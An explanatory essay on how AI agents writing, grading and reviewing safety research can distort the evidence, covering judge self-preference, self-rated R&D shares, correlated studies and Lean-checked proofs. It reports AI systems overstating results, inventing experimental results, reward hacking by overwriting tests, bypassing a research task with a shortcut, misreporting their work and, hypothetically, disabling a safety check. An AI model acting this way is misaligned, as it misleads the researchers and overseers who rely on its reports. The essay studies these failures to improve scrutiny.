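Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, had DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics as 100 human submissions to ICLR. GPT-5.5 gave the AI-written papers significantly higher scores, but people did not prefer them. To save money, Li and colleagues had the DeepSeek models predict results instead of running experiments, and limited each improvement to the size reported in the matching human paper. GPT-5.5 therefore scored papers with invented results higher than papers about real work. It is also worrying, in a tool that might review safety research, that GPT-5.5 kept giving low scores to human papers on subjects such as risk and fairness, even after several revisions, although human readers thought them valuable.

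Evidence from real conferences is more reassuring. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews. At ICLR, reviewers who appeared to have used AI gave human-written papers 0.25 points more than other reviewers did, and papers with signs of AI writing 0.63 points more. The 0.38-point difference, which could have suggested favouritism, disappeared once Sharma and colleagues accounted for the papers' quality. Reviewers who used AI were more lenient with weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak.

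The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Sharma and colleagues studied AI-assisted reviews, in which human reviewers had used AI for some of the writing, and the papers under review usually reported work that people had done. When the team had a model write whole reviews by itself, its scores were so close together that they hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones.

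### Self-preference

Self-preference is the tendency of an AI judge to rate text from its own model, or a close relative, more highly than it deserves. A model that often prefers its own answers is not necessarily biased, since its answers may be better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using tasks that a program can mark. They calculated

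R = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G),

where O(J, G) is the share of the criteria failed by model G's answers that judge J wrongly marks as met. The average covers models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On coding problems, the ratio was about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but its few mistakes were far more likely to favour its own programs. This could be partly because a strong model's faults are harder to see. But when Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. On a test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, most ratios were only slightly above 1.

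A model that misreads a problem when it writes a program may misread it in the same way when it marks the program, so it can pass its own faulty work without anything like vanity. For somebody vetting a paper, this is as harmful as favouritism because the mistake gets through either way.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies counted a lot of uncertainty as self-preference. A judge that cannot solve a problem may choose between two answers almost at random, and so sometimes pick its own wrong one. They therefore measured how often the judge preferred its own inferior answer to a better one, and subtracted how often it preferred another model's equally inferior answer. With this correction, only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

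On one set of open-ended questions, the correction removed the effect entirely for the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models. For the larger ones, it left effects of 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 percentage points, increasing with model size. These are older models from a single family, but other work also suggests that better models are not necessarily fairer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored almost equally. Stronger models often had at least as much self-preference as weaker ones.

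Judging answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average in that study. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families also reduced it. Neither method eliminated it. On medical questions with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than its usual leniency would explain, which could change the ranking of closely matched models.

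### When one model is author, subject and reviewer

In an agent's study of its own model, these problems can reinforce one another. Suppose the model doesn't think that leaving a failed attempt out of a summary counts as hiding a mistake. As the author, it writes 200 conversations that never test this. As the subject, it leaves out any failed attempts. As the grader, it marks those conversations as honest, and as the reviewer, it finds the definition sensible and the result convincing. The paper, code and logs are all consistent, and the model doesn't need to favour itself at any step. The studies above each measure only part of this overlap, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

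**A reviewer from another developer** is the easiest remedy. It avoids direct self-preference and may apply a different standard from the author's for what counts as hiding a mistake. It is only partly independent, because models learn from much of the same text and developers sometimes train them on one another's outputs. GPT-5.5 preferred papers by DeepSeek, another company's model, so changing the developer may not remove a general preference for AI-written papers. Agents4Science used reviewers from three developers, but more than 60% of its accepted papers credited a GPT model as an author, so many of them still had a reviewer from the same developer as an author.

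With several reviewers, the rule for combining their verdicts matters. Suppose three models each catch 70% of serious faults and wrongly flag 10% of sound papers, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote catches 78% of the faults and wrongly flags 3% of the sound papers. Following up every flag catches 97% of the faults but also means checking 27% of the sound papers unnecessarily. Real models share some mistakes, so combining their verdicts would help less than in this example. For a safety claim that people will rely on, the extra checking is probably worth it. The audit by Meng and colleagues missed DeepScientist's trick with the tables because it used a majority rule.

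Human spot checks help most if people choose the sample themselves and mark it before they see the model's grades. Otherwise they may agree with a well-argued wrong answer. If the definition of a hidden mistake is bad, marking more conversations with it repeats the error. People are less likely to share a blind spot that comes from the model's training, but human review is not fully reliable, as the small overlap between the reviewers who found violations in the FARS papers shows.

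**Hidden test items** can measure how much a reviewer misses. An editor adds papers with known faults to the pile, along with clean copies to count false alarms, and doesn't tell the reviewer which papers are tests. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a similar method, with 45 faulty and 15 clean copies in each collection of papers. Judges from three developers decided whether each review had caught the planted error, and a program checked the arithmetic in reviews that claimed a numerical mistake. One of the three judges rechecked uncertain cases with the full paper and confirmed the majority 92.3% of the time, but this judge had already voted on those cases, so the figure is weaker evidence than a new judge's agreement would be.

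A test that plants faults for a reviewer to find needs a fair number of them. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate is about 68% to 99%. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises an experiment in which hundreds of agents reviewed one another's studies, and reports that reviewers do better if they can run the code. About two thirds of those agents ran on Claude models, so many of the reviews probably came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the study.

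The same idea can test the finding itself. Someone who has not seen the agent's prompts can write 50 new conversations in which the model has a real reason to hide a mistake, keep them from the agent, and have people mark the answers. If the model still hides no mistakes, the result no longer depends on the model's judgment of what makes a test hard.

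## How agent-written studies can distort the evidence on AI safety

A study can change what safety researchers believe long before anyone tests its finding on new conversations. A developer may rely on the study in a system card, which reports a model's abilities, risks and test results. A forecaster may use it to estimate how soon AI will do most AI research, and a literature reviewer may count it as one more paper supporting the same conclusion. Once the study is online, developers can also train their next models on it.

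Some of these routes have much better evidence behind them than others.

| Route | What researchers have documented | What is still only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated ability | A developer has published an estimate based on its own models' ratings, and some agents overstate their results | That the published estimate is too high |
| Understated harm | Models describe themselves too favourably | That this has made a published safety argument too optimistic |
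| Double counting | Models from two companies made nearly the same mistakes on one research question | How closely the errors in agent-written studies match in general |
| Feedback through training data | Text about AI behaviour changes models in experiments | That ordinary research papers have a noticeable effect |
| Automated alignment research | Agents do well on a safety problem that a program can score | That this draws effort away from problems that no program can score |

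### When a model rates its own contribution

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so a model is judging work that the same kind of model helped to do. Agent-written studies have the same weakness, although this isn't one of them. Readers can easily miss this. Campbell (2026) put the number in a headline, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, which had no room to explain who did the rating.

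A fairly accurate rater could still produce a figure that is far too high. Suppose Claude led 10% of the work. If the rater recognised 90% of those cases but also credited Claude with 19% of the work that people led, the reported share would be 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.19, or about 26%.

The February figure was below 1%, which makes this explanation unlikely, because a rater that wrongly credited Claude with 19% of human-led work would have produced a higher figure. So if Anthropic used the same rater and the same definition in both months, a constant tendency to favour Claude explains very little of the rise. But the rater's mistakes might have become more common as Claude did more of the work. If an agent writes most of a project's code and notes, a rater reading them could overlook a person who supplied the main idea in a short conversation. Anthropic could test this by asking the people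 involved to rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings.

"Led" is also hard to interpret. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks, it may be responsible for much less than a quarter of the progress, because people may keep the most important tasks for themselves.

Anthropic says it plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would monitor measures such as this one, verify safety practices and report incidents. This should make later figures more trustworthy, but the plan is not evidence that the August figure was right.

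The closest outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if it were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

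METR's finding makes it more believable that Claude does a lot of the research, but it doesn't confirm the 26%. METR's main estimate is that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. That is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work, if much of that quarter is fairly routine.

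Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is plausible, but readers still cannot see the evidence. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, one of the three things its September post had proposed to measure.

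*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that nearly all the evidence on how far AI has automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, similarly point out that companies have been the main source of information about AI's risks. Anthropic had two reasons to publish a high figure at the time. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome a model that builds its successor. Its chief executive was also calling for the industry to slow down, and a high figure made that call more urgent. Neither reason shows that the figure is wrong.

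Replacing the model with human raters would not necessarily solve the problem. The safety argument in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 used subjective estimates from a survey about how people used the company's models. In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer with enough access to notice the weakness, judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

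Even a correct estimate of how much AI helps can lead to very different forecasts. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses Anthropic's claim that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. If the observed gain was fourfold, doubling progress would take a gain of about fortyfold. The post's own guess is that progress would double if everyone worked about five times as fast. A true fourfold gain would therefore be close to alarming on Redwood's view, but far from alarming on Anthropic's. A forecaster who accepts Redwood's view has much more reason to find out whether the fourfold figure came from careful measurement or from flattering guesses.

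Developers can also underestimate how much research their models can do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's August report on the models it had in July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Errors in either direction matter because these estimates affect both how impressive a model looks and which precautions a company has to take.

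### The dispute over a "Claude-led" discovery

A correct scientific result can also mislead people about what AI agents can do if they misjudge how much of the work the agents did. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) describes the argument that followed the announcement.

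Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Claude's discovery of a viral DNA pattern was essentially the same as unpublished work by the team there. The team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre had described the pattern in his doctoral work.

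Claude might have learned the answer from its users, but Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not read them. The agents may also have found the pattern with little help, since two groups that search the same kind of data can make the same discovery.

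The full prompts and logs would help distinguish these explanations. If a person told the agents which part of the viral DNA to examine and what an interesting pattern would look like, the agents did a large search very quickly. If the agents chose the target themselves, they did something closer to what a scientist does. A forecaster should treat those as different abilities, even though the enzyme is real either way. The dispute shows that people can disagree about an agent's autonomy after a widely reported success, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic exaggerated.

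### From a flattering answer to a safety argument

An underestimate of harm could spread if a system card treats a model's prediction about its own behavior as a measurement. Suppose a model predicts that in 5% of tasks it would switch off a safety check that was slowing it down, and a system card cites 5% as the actual rate.

The error grows if a safety argument multiplies several such figures. A developer might argue that its model disables a check in 5% of tasks and its monitoring program misses 10% of those cases, so only 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of tasks would involve an unnoticed case. If the true rates are 20% and 30%, the share is 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%, which means 600 unnoticed cases in 10,000 tasks instead of 50. The two underestimates are especially likely to occur together if the same model supplied both figures.

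Blandfort and Pawar measured the flattering bias in the first step of this example, so that step is realistic. The later steps are hypothetical, and a competent safety team would usually test the behaviour directly. The bias could still mislead a team in a hurry when a direct test would take weeks, because the team is then most likely to rely on the model's answer.

An agent can also offer false reassurance by presenting weak negative results as substantive findings, as the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did. A negative result means little if the test was too small to detect the effect. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, an agent needs about 300 conversations if the behaviour occurs in 1% of them, and about 3,000 if it occurs in 0.1%. An agent that stops at 50 and reports that the model "does not" behave this way is overstating its evidence, which mainly shows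 that the behaviour is not very common.

False reassurance may also last longer than a false alarm. If a paper reports that a model blackmails its users, the developer has a strong reason to rerun the experiment and report any mistake it finds. Far fewer people have a reason to recheck a paper that found no problem. But a frightening result gets more attention at first, and many people may remember it after it has been corrected. Both kinds of error could therefore build up in the evidence on alignment, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, since they concern different models and behaviours.

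*Measuring AI R&D Automation* adds the more general worry that AI systems could deliberately sabotage alignment experiments.

### Why ten studies by one model are not ten studies

Ten papers that reach the same conclusion are usually more convincing than one, because ten research teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. But if one model designed all ten studies, it may have made the same mistake in each, even if the papers list different people as authors.

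Statisticians describe the loss of information with an effective number of studies. Suppose that n studies estimate the same quantity, that each estimate has variance σ², and that the errors of any two studies have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If the studies were independent, ρ would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/n. The effective number, n_eff, is the number of independent studies that would give an average with the same variance:

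n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ten studies and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of independent studies is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number for 10 studies | Effective number for 100 studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

As the number of studies (n) grows, the effective number of independent studies approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between studies. At a correlation of 0.6, going from 10 studies to 100 adds only about as much information as a tenth of an independent study. Automated systems can therefore add many studies to a literature while adding little information.

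The effect on a reader's beliefs can be large. Suppose each study is strong enough to triple the odds that a claim is true. Ten independent studies would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If the ten studies together provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, they would multiply the odds by roughly six. A reader who initially thought the claim unlikely should be almost certain of it if the studies are independent, but still fairly doubtful if they are worth only 1.6.

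Using several models helps if their mistakes differ. Suppose the ten studies come from models by five developers, two studies for each, and that errors have a correlation of 0.6 within a developer and 0.2 between developers. Each study then shares a developer with one other study and has a different developer from the remaining eight, so the effective number of independent studies is 10 / (1 + 0.6 + 8 × 0.2), or about 3.1. That is twice the effective number for ten studies by one model, but still far below ten.

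These correlations are invented, because there is no good general estimate of ρ for agent-written studies. In the repeat by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all of Claude's failures even in different software, so a study is not necessarily independent just because it uses a model from another developer. But the repeat covered only one research question, and two models can fail in the same ways without getting the same wrong number.

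Agreement between papers can't show how large ρ, the correlation between their errors, is, because ten careful studies of the same fact should agree if they are all right. To measure the errors, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. They could build small models with a known fault, such as one that hides exactly 12% of its mistakes, and ask the same agent to investigate each model several times from scratch. If the agent's estimates were all too low for one model and all too high for another, the studies would share much of their error.

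The calculation separates two parts of the variation in errors. One part varies from one known model to the next but is the same for every study of that model, and the other varies between repeated studies. Then

ρ = shared variance / (shared variance + individual variance).

With a shared variance of 9 and an individual variance of 6, in squared percentage points, ρ is 9/15 = 0.6. Researchers could repeat the exercise with different agents, or with the same agent and different software, to find out where the shared error comes from. They should also check the average error, because if an agent reports a rate 10 points too low on every question, averaging will not remove that bias and the formula above does not capture it.

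The estimate would apply best to problems like the ones in the test. An agent's errors might be much more similar on a vague question about honesty than on a planted fault with a precise rate. The formula also assumes that a reader sees all the studies, so the failed attempts that developers don't report would make ten published papers even weaker evidence.

### Papers as training text

Language models learn from public text, which includes papers about how language models behave. A claim that models of a certain kind cheat or tell the truth could therefore influence a later model of that kind. Two groups have tested whether such text affects models.

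Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, had a model write two collections of fictional documents. One portrayed Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The other stated that Claude never does this. The documents discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. Models trained further on the first collection flattered users a little more, reasoned deceptively more often and occasionally overwrote the tests meant to check their code. The second collection left these behaviours unchanged or made them less common. Ordinary training afterwards to be helpful and honest removed the most serious effects.

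In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied how much text about AI behaviour was in each one's training data. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training to act as an assistant shrank these differences but did not eliminate them.

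The experiments are good evidence that descriptions of AI can affect a model's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that agent-written papers do so in practice. Both teams used documents written for the experiments, and used far more of them than a model would normally see. If each of FARS's 166 papers has 10,000 tokens, they would make up about one part in six million of a 10-trillion-token training set. The models that Tice and colleagues trained were also small by current standards, and choosing an action in a written scenario differs from taking it during a long task.

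The dose could be larger than this calculation implies, because news stories and blog posts repeat popular findings and some developers give scientific text extra weight. Papers about safety tests also pose a more direct problem, because a model trained on a paper that prints its test questions may recognise them later. But readers need to see every prompt to judge a test. One compromise is to publish most of the prompts with a marker that lets developers filter them out of training data, and to keep the rest for outside auditors.

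The experiments also suggest that a false paper calling models honest might make later models trained on it slightly more honest, while an accurate paper about deception might make them slightly less so. That would be a poor reason to suppress bad news. Developers can't fix a fault that nobody reports, and they can filter papers about deception out of the training data or outweigh them with other text.

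Agents can also pass on descriptions of themselves without any training, which is much faster. *Autoreflection* describes agents on the OpenClaw system that edit their own identity and memory files and post accounts of how they work for other agents to read. The study draws on 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from Moltbook's first twelve days. An agent could read that agents like it are careful about evidence, add this to its own file, and repeat it the next day when asked to describe itself. A study of that agent would then find a confident self-report that came from another agent's post. *Autoreflection* relies on what the agents wrote, so it can't show whether such descriptions also change how carefully they work.

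### Safety research that a program can score

Agents may distort the evidence simply by doing more of the research that suits them. Wen and colleagues (2026) built the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, in which several Claude agents work in parallel on a standard alignment problem, which is that people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To simulate this, researchers train a strong model on examples labeled by a weaker one and measure how much of its ability the strong model keeps despite the weaker model's mistakes.

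The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The teacher is the weak model, the student is the strong model trained on the teacher's labels, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 0.75. A program can calculate this fraction within minutes after training ends, so an agent can try an idea, check the result and try another.

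Two human researchers recovered 0.23 of the gap in a week. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But when the team tried the best method on one of Anthropic's production models, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also bypassed the problem. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model use that answer instead of learning from the teacher.

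The program could measure how close the student came to the ceiling, but not whether a method would still work on a different model or whether a trick with common answers is relevant to supervising a more capable AI. People had to notice the trick and decide that it didn't count.

Much of the work on AI safety has no such score. Nobody can write a program that decides whether "hiding a mistake" should include leaving a failed attempt out of a summary, or whether an argument for trusting a model would still hold once the model can recognise most tests. Kirgis and colleagues list the work by Wen and colleagues among tasks that a program can verify, but they argue that agents can't choose good hypotheses, or decide what evidence would settle a question, by repeatedly improving a score. In their experiment, the agents did all the engineering without help but failed at that part of the research.

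If agents greatly speed up measurable research but not the rest, the measurable part of the field will grow fastest. A funder who counted papers or improved scores could then believe that alignment was progressing well even if there was no progress on conceptual problems. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic was also on well-specified tasks, so capabilities could improve quickly during the same period. This is a prediction, though, and human researchers have always preferred problems with clear scores too. Better agents might also help with conceptual work, for example by finding a counterexample to a proposed definition.

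A more optimistic reply is that agents can correct the literature as well as add to it. They can rerun experiments that no human would get credit for repeating, and some benchmarks, such as CORE-Bench, already test whether agents can reproduce published results from the original code and data. Agents also seem to be better at finding faults than at fixing them. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents consulted AI reviewers over dozens of rounds of revision. Those reviewers never recommended accepting a paper, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders made later.

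The reliability of agent-written research depends heavily on who checks it. Suppose that agents write 1,000 studies, of which 300 are wrong, and that other agents check them all. If the checkers catch 80% of the wrong studies and mistakenly reject 10% of the sound ones, 60 wrong and 630 sound studies remain, so about 9% of the remaining studies are wrong. If the checkers are copies of the agent that wrote the studies and tend to miss the same errors, they might catch only 30% of the wrong ones. Then 210 wrong studies would remain with the 630 sound ones, and a quarter of the studies that passed would be wrong.

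## How much weight to give a single study

A reader who knew that a quarter of agent-written studies were wrong would still have to judge whether a particular study was one of them. Researchers disagree about whether a paper deserves less trust because an agent wrote it.

### Judging the work or its author

Meng and colleagues think a paper should provide the same trail from claim to evidence whether a person or a machine wrote it, a standard they call "author-agnostic". Tang and colleagues disagree. They argue that reviewers cannot give AI-generated papers "the usual assumption of good faith", so they had the FARS reviewers check each paper for eight kinds of failure, from hallucinated references to faulty mathematics. In other ways their standard was more lenient than a conference's. Reviewers were not to mark a paper down for being short, and they were to count a good experiment that refuted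 its own hypothesis as a full contribution.

Both positions reach the same verdict when people can settle the claim by checking the artefacts. If a paper reports a score of 80 and an outsider reruns the code and also gets 80, the score is real regardless of who wrote the code.

A strictly author-neutral standard and the FARS view differ when the files are missing or don't settle the question. Under the author-neutral standard, a claim that can't be traced to its evidence fails, even if a careful person made it. The FARS view gives the benefit of the doubt to human authors but not to agents.

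Judging every study by its logs, regardless of who wrote it, would mean rejecting much of the human literature, since few researchers publish complete logs. It would also ignore useful information about who did the work. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Kimi Code misreported its work far more often than Codex did, so a reader who has no files should trust Codex much more than Kimi Code. That gap is also a reason not to mark down all AI research by the same amount. Without a comparable figure for human papers, nobody knows how much less to trust AI papers than human ones.

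Even when people agree on a standard for research, readers may have to decide how much to believe a result before anyone has checked it against that standard. This happened with OpenAI's math results. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said that the company takes responsibility for its results and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians. Fournier-Facio, one of the critics, wanted the company held to the same academic standards as everyone else.

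### Updating on a report

A sensible compromise is to let a paper's origin affect where a reader starts, and then let evidence about the work move them. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are how believable the claim was before the report. A 25% chance, for example, is odds of 1 to 3. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an agent would write a report in 80% of cases where the claim is true and 20% of cases where it is false. The ratio is 4, and multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives odds of 4 to 3, or about 57%. If the agent would have reported success either way, the ratio is 1 and the report should not change the odds, however well written it is.

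The rule also explains why the two standards agree when the evidence is good. Suppose a reader gives a claim an 80% chance of being true if it comes from a laboratory they trust and 50% if it comes from an unfamiliar agent. Outsiders then rerun the experiment and get a result that is 20 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The two probabilities rise to 99% and 95%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to about four. If the result were only 1.5 times more likely, the probabilities would be 86% and 60%, and the reader's opinion of the author would still matter a great deal.

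### What unreported attempts do to the evidence

A typical statistical test lets a false claim through 5% of the time. If it also detects a true effect 80% of the time, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, which would raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 25% to 84%.

That ratio is only right for a single attempt. Suppose the agent makes 20 attempts, reports one success and leaves out the rest. Even if the claim is false, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the claim is true, a success somewhere in the 20 is almost certain. The likelihood ratio falls to 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6, and the same reader should move only from 25% to 34%. (This treats the attempts as independent. Attempts that reuse the same data tend to succeed or fail together, which would make a false success somewhat less likely.)

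Reporting all 20 attempts can reverse the conclusion. If the claim is false and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 38% chance that exactly one attempt will succeed. If the claim is true and each test has an 80% chance of detecting the effect, exactly one success would hardly ever happen. One success in 20 is therefore strong evidence against the claim, though that success seemed to support it when reported alone. A reader should look for the number of attempts before anything else in the logs.

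Missing logs are only weak evidence of a problem, because most automated research systems don't release them. If 60% of sound papers and 75% of unsound ones came without logs, missing logs would multiply the odds that a paper is sound by 0.8, which is only a small change. It is more worrying if the authors refuse to send logs when a reviewer asks.

### A ranking of checks

The maximum likelihood ratio depends on what kind of check is possible. *Autonomous Research Agents* ranks checks in eight levels, by whether passing guarantees that the claim is true and by how hard it is for an agent to pass without deserving to. The table lists five of these levels, from strongest to weakest, which cover most of what a reader will meet.

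| Check | What it can establish | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | That a statement follows from the axioms | The paper may make a different statement |
| Executable test | That the code gets this score on these inputs | The score may come from another method or measure the wrong thing |
| Physical measurement or simulation | That a sample has a certain property | The instruments may miss something, and the explanation remains untested |
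| Human judgement | That an expert finds the design and argument sound | The expert may see only part of the work |
| Model opinion | Little by itself | The model may share the author's mistakes |

The other three levels are checks of cited sources, scores from a model trained to judge answers, and agreement among agents or entries in their logs.

A model's own opinion of its work can be weak evidence. The survey describes an audit in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, none of which the audit could verify. Even physical measurements can be disputed. An automated laboratory called A-Lab reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, but other researchers later questioned how well it had identified them.

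Most research by AI agents relies on the lower half of the ladder. This is mainly because people give them questions outside mathematics, and very few of those can be answered with a formal proof.

The ladder ranks checks rather than papers, and one paper usually needs several, so readers should weigh each claim by the check that applies to it. An agent that controls telescopes can learn from follow-up observations whether it pointed them at the right object, but those observations don't test its explanation of what it saw. In a study of a language model, a program can recount the conversations in which a grader marked the model as giving in to a user. Deciding whether the grader was right takes judgement, and so does concluding from those conversations that "this model resists pressure". An accurate count can easily make that conclusion look better supported than it is.

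There are two reasons not to follow the ranking too rigidly. It orders checks by their independence from the agent, not their relevance, and an expert's opinion on the right question can be worth more than a correct proof of the wrong statement. It also puts logs near the bottom, which makes sense for logs the agents write themselves, but a log the agent could not edit deserves a higher place.

Human judgement and model opinion are also less separate than they appear in the table. Reviewers disclosed help from a language model in about three quarters of the FARS reviews, though mostly for polishing and summarising. Their confidence averaged 4.30 out of 5 when they gave the lowest rating and 3.46 when they gave the highest rating any paper received. If their confidence was justified, their rejections were stronger evidence than their approvals.

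### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics allows the best kind of check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, and about 45% of them included Lean code. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

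None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI had warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", in notes quoted by *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release. Roughly 400 manuscripts had no Lean code, so the three withdrawals are less than 1% of them. The share with serious errors could be higher, because nobody could have read the rest carefully in a day.

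The dispute about origin almost disappears once Lean has checked a theorem, because the reader doesn't have to trust OpenAI or know anything about its model. If a manuscript has no Lean code, the reader has to weigh the author's record until an expert has gone through the proof. When OpenAI published its model's attempts at a set of research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), it acknowledged that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

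Somebody still has to check that the Lean code proves the claim in the paper. Xena, a blog about Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false statement as well-formed, although it would never accept a proof of it.

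This matters for OpenAI's release because in about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One manuscript gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only one of its corollaries. A reader who saw only that the paper had Lean code would wrongly think the main theorem had been checked in Lean.

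The code also has to run. When Anthropic asked the blogger to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blogger's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In November, the blogger wrote that nobody had yet run all the necessary tests on many of OpenAI's results, but saw no reason to expect failures.

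Selection also works differently for proofs. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published results on 372 of them, or about 9%. Whether a published theorem is true doesn't depend on the other 91%, or on how many attempts the proof took.

The failures matter for claims about the model's ability. A reader who heard only about 372 problems might think the model solves most of what it tries, when it solves about one in eleven, including partial solutions. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company released statistics on attempted problems along with the results. That was an improvement on its August announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented "a selection of ten results".

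Studies of how a model behaves are much harder to verify than these manuscripts. No program can prove that a model resists pressure from users, and every unreported attempt weakens the evidence that it does.

### An invented example

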